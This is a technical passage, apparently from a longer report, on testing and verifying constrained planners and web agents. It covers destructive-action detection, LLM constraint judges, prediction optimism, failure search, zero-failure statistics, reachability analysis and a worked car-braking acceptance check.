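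*WebOperator* (Dihan, Hashem and colleagues, 2025) describes a web agent whose search is designed around this difficulty. The agent tries safe actions, such as scrolling, before destructive ones that change stored data, such as submitting a form. Before acting, it treats most button clicks and the Enter key as potentially destructive, unless the button has a label such as "search" or "back". To return to an earlier page, it replays the steps in a second browser tab and compares each page with a saved copy, abandoning the attempt if they differ.

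After each action, the agent also inspects the requests the browser sent. It treats requests that only fetch data as safe and those that submit, change or delete data as destructive. After a destructive action, it discards all its earlier states and starts a new tree from the current page, much like a receding-horizon planner. With the language model GPT-4o, the agent completed 54.6% of the web tasks in the WebArena benchmark.

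That score measures completed tasks, not avoided damage. The second check happens after the action, so it can stop the agent from returning to invalid pages but can't recover a deleted record. Both checks can also fail. If a site deletes an item through an ordinary link, the click looks safe both before and after, and a later replay might repeat the click.

An agent therefore has to predict the effects of an irreversible action before taking it. *R-WoM* (2025) uses a language model to simulate several steps for each action the agent might take on a computer. *Lookahead-R* (2026) trains a model to predict whether a tool call will succeed and how long it will take, without making the call. These predictions are hardest when the environment has a hidden state. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) distinguishes web search, where the conversation contains the state, from a computer terminal, whose internal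 state changes with each command. A model can't reliably predict what a delete command will remove if the files have never appeared on the screen.

Prediction errors also accumulate from step to step. *Q-Learning With World Models* (2026) keeps its search tree short for this reason, but a short tree can miss harm that appears later.

Many constraints on these agents, such as "Do not reveal confidential information", have no formula, so developers may ask a language model to judge whether a planned action breaks the rule. The model's judgment is an estimate, even when it answers yes or no. If it misses 2% of forbidden actions, independently, and a search proposes 50 of them, the chance that at least one passes is about 64%. Using the same model to propose actions, predict their outcomes and judge them increases the risk, because one misunderstanding can affect all three steps.

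Developers can measure the judge's error rate on labelled examples and set a stricter threshold, but that rate applies only to actions similar to the examples. A limit that must hold every time needs a check outside the language model. If the agent must never delete customer records, its account should not have permission to delete them.

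## Testing a constrained planner before use

The guarantees for constrained planners depend on assumptions about the model, the disturbances and the computer, and tests can show whether those assumptions hold for a particular planner. The order of the tests matters, because a planner can pass every test of its constraint and still cause harm that the constraint doesn't cover.

*Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) draws on 163 works and sorts the evidence into four levels: the model's predictions, the planner's choices, the behaviour of the running system, and its operation over time, including alarms and software updates. It stresses that good results at one level do not imply good results at the next.

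### Does the constraint capture the harm?

The constraint requires the car's measured distance to the wall to stay at or above zero. If the distance sensor sits 1 m behind the front bumper, the car can hit the wall at a measured distance of 1 m without breaking the constraint. Wang and colleagues point out that a safety cost that covers only collisions may leave out excessive force, spills and dropped objects.

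A designer can test a constraint by evaluating it on recordings of accidents, near misses and harmless runs. The constraint has a gap if an accident satisfies it, and may be needlessly strict if a harmless run violates it. The designer should also record how severe each accident was, since a change that prevents many scrapes but makes a fatal crash more likely is not an improvement.

Testers need a source other than the planner's own sensors and networks to determine which runs were harmful. Wang and colleagues call this source the evaluation oracle, and every kind has weaknesses. Instruments can miss delayed damage, a simulator may leave out the same effects as the planner's model, human raters disagree, and a trained judge makes its own errors.

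### Prediction error along the planner's own plans

A low prediction error on recorded actions says little about the actions that a planner will choose. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *CriticJEPA*, measured the difference on a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. From each of 300 saved states, they ran eight plans from each of three sources in the simulator and compared the results with the model's predictions. Optimism is the actual error at the end of the plan minus the predicted one:

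| Source of the plans | Mean optimism | Rank correlation, predicted and actual error | Model picked the best of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded actions | 1.9 | 0.41 | 27% |
| Gradient search | 17.4 | −0.03 | 12% |
| Network trained to propose plans | 1.2 | 0.28 | 22% |

The model's predictions were about nine times as optimistic for plans from gradient search as for recorded actions, and it picked the best plan no more often than chance (12.5%). In a separate test, the first ten search steps reduced the actual error from 25.3 to 23.0. After 90 steps, the actual error had risen to 23.4, although the predicted error had kept falling.

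*pico-WAM* (Pandya, 2026) compares two models for pushing a T-shaped block onto a target. One was trained only on demonstrations, and the other was also trained on simulated outcomes of altered actions. Their prediction errors were almost equal on recorded actions from unseen demonstrations, at 0.011 and 0.012. On random actions, the first model's predictions of the block's position were off by 14.8 pixels and the second's by 7.1. With the better of two search methods, the first model's planner covered 43.8% of the target on average and the second's covered 78.4%. Even the second model greatly overestimated the progress its planner's chosen plans would make, predicting 10.9 pixels when the actual progress was 1.2.

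The gap between predicted and actual returns is not always large. *Dream-MPC* (2026) found only small differences when its planner swung up a simulated two-link pendulum, and suggests that a short horizon and re-planning explain this. In Younger's tests, the overestimate rose from about 2.1 at ten steps to about 2.5 at thirty, though each horizon had its own model. A designer therefore has to measure the gap for the planner that will be used.

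Wang and colleagues recommend running each plan in a fixed set of candidates from the same starting state, both in the model and in an independent simulator or test rig. The most important count is how many unsafe plans pass in the model. If three plans out of 100 wrongly pass and those three have the highest predicted rewards, the planner will choose one of them every time. The designer should also check that the set contains a safe plan, because accurate scoring can't help if every candidate is unsafe.

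A model's overall prediction error can hide the errors that matter for planning. In *Not All Errors Matter* (2026), noise in one state variable could send a simulated agent towards the wrong goal, and 35 of 240 runs ended in a hazard. The total prediction error did not indicate which runs would fail. *Action-Consequence Alignment for Reliable Planning and Self-Improving in Latent World Models* (2026) found that, for some altered actions, the model predicted a result closer to the recorded outcome than it did for the true action, even though the altered actions led to a different physical result.

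### Running the whole system with deliberate faults

Re-planning corrects some prediction errors, but delays and sensor faults add new ones. The next test therefore runs the complete planner on the computer it will use in operation, with a simulator that differs from the planner's model. The designer introduces weaker brakes, late solver results, biased measurements and rare events, first one at a time and then together.

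The safeguards need the same testing. Wang and colleagues suggest delaying alarms, disabling monitors and making the backup controller unavailable. They also recommend timing each response against the last moment when it could still prevent harm. At 13 m/s and 50 m from the wall, the car uses up its dry-road margin of 7.75 m in 0.6 seconds. If the alarm and the handover to the backup together take 0.7 seconds, the backup can't prevent the crash.

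The designer should report results separately for normal conditions, changed conditions, rare hazards and deliberate attacks, because a combined failure rate depends on how many tests of each kind were run. The report should also include how often the system finished its task. *Physical AI* (2026) points out that changing the control rate alters the system under evaluation, so the designer should repeat the tests after any such change.

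### Searching for failures

Random tests rarely find rare failures, so designers also use algorithms that search for them. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) distinguishes three aims: finding any failure, finding the most likely one, and estimating how often failures occur. The algorithms change the test conditions and observe the result, so they need no access to the planner's internal workings.

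For the car, a search could vary brake strength, delay and sensor bias to minimize the final distance to the wall, but it may return an extreme combination that never occurs in practice. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) instead looks for the most likely sequence of disturbances that leads to a failure. It applies this method to a prototype aircraft collision-avoidance system, where the failures are near mid-air collisions. A variant finds failures that occur in one system but not in another, which helps in comparing a new version with the old one.

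*Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) warns that searches for individual failures tend to converge on a single one. The designer should therefore fix each failure, keep it as a permanent test and search again. A search that finds no failures does not prove that the planner is safe. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* reports attacks that won more than 97% of games against KataGo, a superhuman Go program. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* says such attacks give a lower bound on a program's worst-case loss, so a stronger attacker may find a worse failure.

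Importance sampling estimates a failure rate by testing dangerous conditions more often than they occur, then weighting the results to match how often they do occur. Suppose one trip in 1,000 is on a wet road, but the designer makes half of 1,000 simulated trips wet. Each wet trip then counts as $0.001/0.5=0.002$ of a trip. If 100 wet trips end in a crash and no dry ones do, the estimated crash rate is $100\times0.002/1{,}000$, or one in 5,000. Without the extra wet trips, 1,000 simulations would have an 82% chance of containing no crash. If wet roads are five times as common as the designer assumed, however, the true crash rate is five times the estimate.

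*ROBOGATE* (2026) searches for the boundary where a robot policy succeeds half the time. That boundary is useful for a grasping robot, but a car with a crash limit of one in 10,000 would exceed that limit in much easier conditions.

### What to log and how to read it

At every step, the planner should log the measured state, the chosen plan with its predicted states, and the state that followed. It should also log predicted and actual violations, whether the solver found a plan, proved that none exists or ran out of time, the slack on each soft constraint, the solve time, and which controller acted. Software and model versions belong in the log too. Combinations of these records point to different faults:

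| Pattern in the log | Likely fault | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| A real violation, but none in the plan | Model error or sensor bias | Repeat the run with independent measurements |
| Harm without a violation in the plan or in reality | The constraint leaves out the harm | Rewrite the constraint and test it on recordings |
| Infeasible steps although predictions were accurate | The horizon is too short or the terminal condition is missing | Lengthen the horizon or add the condition |
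| Infeasible steps after large prediction errors | Disturbances exceed the assumed bound | Measure the errors again and widen the margins |
| Slack in use although a plan without slack exists | The penalty weight is too low | Solve the same step with hard constraints |
| Backup activations after the slowest solves | Too little computing time | Repeat those states with a longer time limit |
| Frequent backup activations with accurate predictions and fast solves | The filter is too strict, or the policy keeps proposing unsafe actions | Check the rejected actions in an independent simulator |

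The pattern narrows down the cause but doesn't prove it. Wang and colleagues attribute a failure to the earliest error, such as a lack of wet roads in the training data, and leave the cause open when they can't identify it from the records.

Replacing one component at a time gives stronger evidence. When Pandya scored the learned proposals with exact simulator costs, coverage rose by 12.2 percentage points. Generating the proposals from exact simulator states, while keeping the learned scores, brought no detectable gain. For this planner, improving the scoring was therefore more useful than improving the proposals.

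### How little a clean record proves

If each trial fails independently with probability $p$, the probability of no failures in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of $p$ at which this probability falls to 0.05:

$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

*Physical AI* calculates that a planner with no failures in 20 trials could still have a failure rate of up to 13.9%, or up to 5.8% with no failures in 50. Kim and colleagues ran 288 parking trials without a failure, so the failure rate could still be up to about 1% overall, or about 3% for each of the three settings alone.

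A designer needs about 30,000 trials without a failure to show at 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in 10,000. If one trial fails, the total needed rises to about 47,400. At ten minutes each, 30,000 trials take 5,000 hours, so designers run most of them in simulation. Those trials put a limit only on the simulated failure rate, but real trials can help correct the simulation. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) reports that pairing simulated trials with real ones reduces the number of real trials needed by up to a quarter if the two agree closely, and not at all if they are almost unrelated.

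A lower standard needs far fewer trials. *CORE-RL* (2026) calculates that 45 episodes without a failure are enough to show a failure rate below 5% at 90% confidence. If one episode fails, the required total rises to 77.

These figures assume independent trials. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026) notes that each job in a robot run depends on the state left by earlier jobs, so the run should be the unit of analysis unless the calculation accounts for this dependence. Thirty runs of ten jobs each, all without a failure, then count as 30 trials rather than 300, and the upper bound on the failure rate is 9.5% of runs instead of 1% of jobs.

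Missed failures also weaken the result. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to medical evidence, advises readers of a study that reports no adverse events to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. If a test car's impact sensor detects only half of all contacts, the true contact rate could still be about 2% after 300 trials with no detected contact.

With repeated attempts, a faulty planner can pass a test by luck. A planner that fails in 1% of trials has a 4.9% chance of passing 300 in a row. If a team tests ten such versions and releases the first one to pass, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will pass. Wang and colleagues recommend setting acceptance thresholds before anyone sees the final results. The team should also report every version it tested.

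The upper limit is a cautious bound, so it can mislead designers who use it as an estimate. Suppose an old planner has a known failure rate of 0.5%, and a new one has passed 288 trials. The new planner's upper limit is 1%, so the old one looks safer by that comparison. But a Bayesian calculation that starts by treating all failure rates as equally likely gives the new planner an expected rate of 0.34%, which makes it look safer. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that cautious bounds can backfire in this way. They recommend starting from what is already known, for example from tests of the brakes, because different "neutral" starting assumptions can lead to conflicting decisions.

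### What formal verification can add

Reachability analysis computes a set that contains every state the system could reach from a range of starting states, under every disturbance within a bound. If this set contains no unsafe states, the system is safe in all those cases, including rare ones that tests would miss.

The computed set is usually larger than the true one. Suppose a controller halves the state at each step, $x^{+}=x-0.5x$, and $x$ starts between −1 and 1. A calculation that treats the two $x$ terms as unrelated gives a range of −1.5 to 1.5 after one step, although the true range is −0.5 to 0.5. After three steps it gives about ±3.4 instead of ±0.125. A failed proof may therefore mean only that the calculation was too coarse. More precise methods track how the terms are related, but they require more computation, especially for systems with many state variables or large neural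 networks.

A proof applies to the real system only if its equations, starting range and disturbance bound cover what happens in operation, and if the controller that runs is the one in the proof. The proof must also include the controller's delays and the system's motion between planning steps. Wang and colleagues add that a statistical prediction interval is not a reachability guarantee. Verification works better for a small backup controller with known equations than for a large planner with a learned model. The designer can then test the proof's assumptions, for example by checking whether the brakes ever deliver less than the assumed minimum.

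### What current evaluations leave out

Wang and colleagues find that few studies trace a failure from the prediction to the harm. Studies of models often report accuracy without showing which prediction changed the plan, and studies of planners seldom keep the futures the planner rejected. Tests of running systems count collisions without recording the model's internal state. No resource they examined measures all of these along with timely intervention and recovery from a bad update.

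Wang and colleagues identify updates as the largest gap at the operational level. A new model can change the predictions, the ranking of plans and the right alarm thresholds at once, but most studies test a single version. They recommend repeating a fixed set of old tests for every release, adding tests for newly discovered hazards, and checking that the team can restore the previous version. They present their protocols as recommendations that the field has not yet validated.

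### An acceptance check for the car

Suppose the car's planner starts full braking when its sensor reads 50 m, and the designer wants to approve an approach speed of 13 m/s on dry roads. Before testing, the designer sets the conditions the car must survive: brakes as weak as 1.8 m/s², a solver delay of up to 0.2 seconds, and a sensor that reads up to 1 m too far. During the delay the car keeps its speed. The distance it needs is

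$$\frac{v^2}{2b}+v\tau+e ,$$

where $b$ is the braking deceleration, $\tau$ the delay and $e$ the sensor error. The table shows the real distance left when the car stops:

| Delay and sensor error | Brakes at 2.0 m/s² | Brakes at 1.8 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.75 m | 3.06 m |
| 0.2 s delay | 5.15 m | 0.46 m |
| Sensor reads 1 m too far | 6.75 m | 2.06 m |
| Both | 4.15 m | Hits the wall at 1.4 m/s |

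The car passes the test with any one or two of the three faults, but crashes with all three. The crash would not show in the car's log, because the sensor still reads 1 m when the car touches the wall. The designer needs to measure the distance independently, for example with a tape measure on the test track.

In the worst case, a car approaching at 12.9 m/s has 0.2 m to spare, and just 15 milliseconds of extra delay would use that up. At 12.5 m/s it has 3.1 m to spare. Weaker brakes, a longer delay and a larger sensor error all increase the distance needed, so if the formula is right, this worst case covers every combination within the chosen ranges.

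Next, the designer searches outside those ranges. At 12.5 m/s, with the delay and sensor error at their limits, the car reaches the wall if the brakes slow it by less than 1.68 m/s². Brake tests on the fleet can show how often brakes are that weak. The designer also stops the solver just before the 50 m mark and checks that the backup applies the brakes within 0.2 seconds.

Finally, the real car makes 300 independent approaches to a soft barrier, under conditions drawn at random from those expected in use. If it never touches the barrier, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate under those conditions is 1%. That is too few trials to support a crash limit of one in 10,000, which would also require the worst-case calculation and evidence that conditions rarely fall outside the ranges it assumes.

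The approval covers dry roads only. On a wet road, braking at 1.5 m/s² with the same delay and sensor error, the car would need 55.6 m to stop from 12.5 m/s. For use in all weather, the designer would have to lower the approach speed to 11.8 m/s or less and repeat the tests on wet roads.
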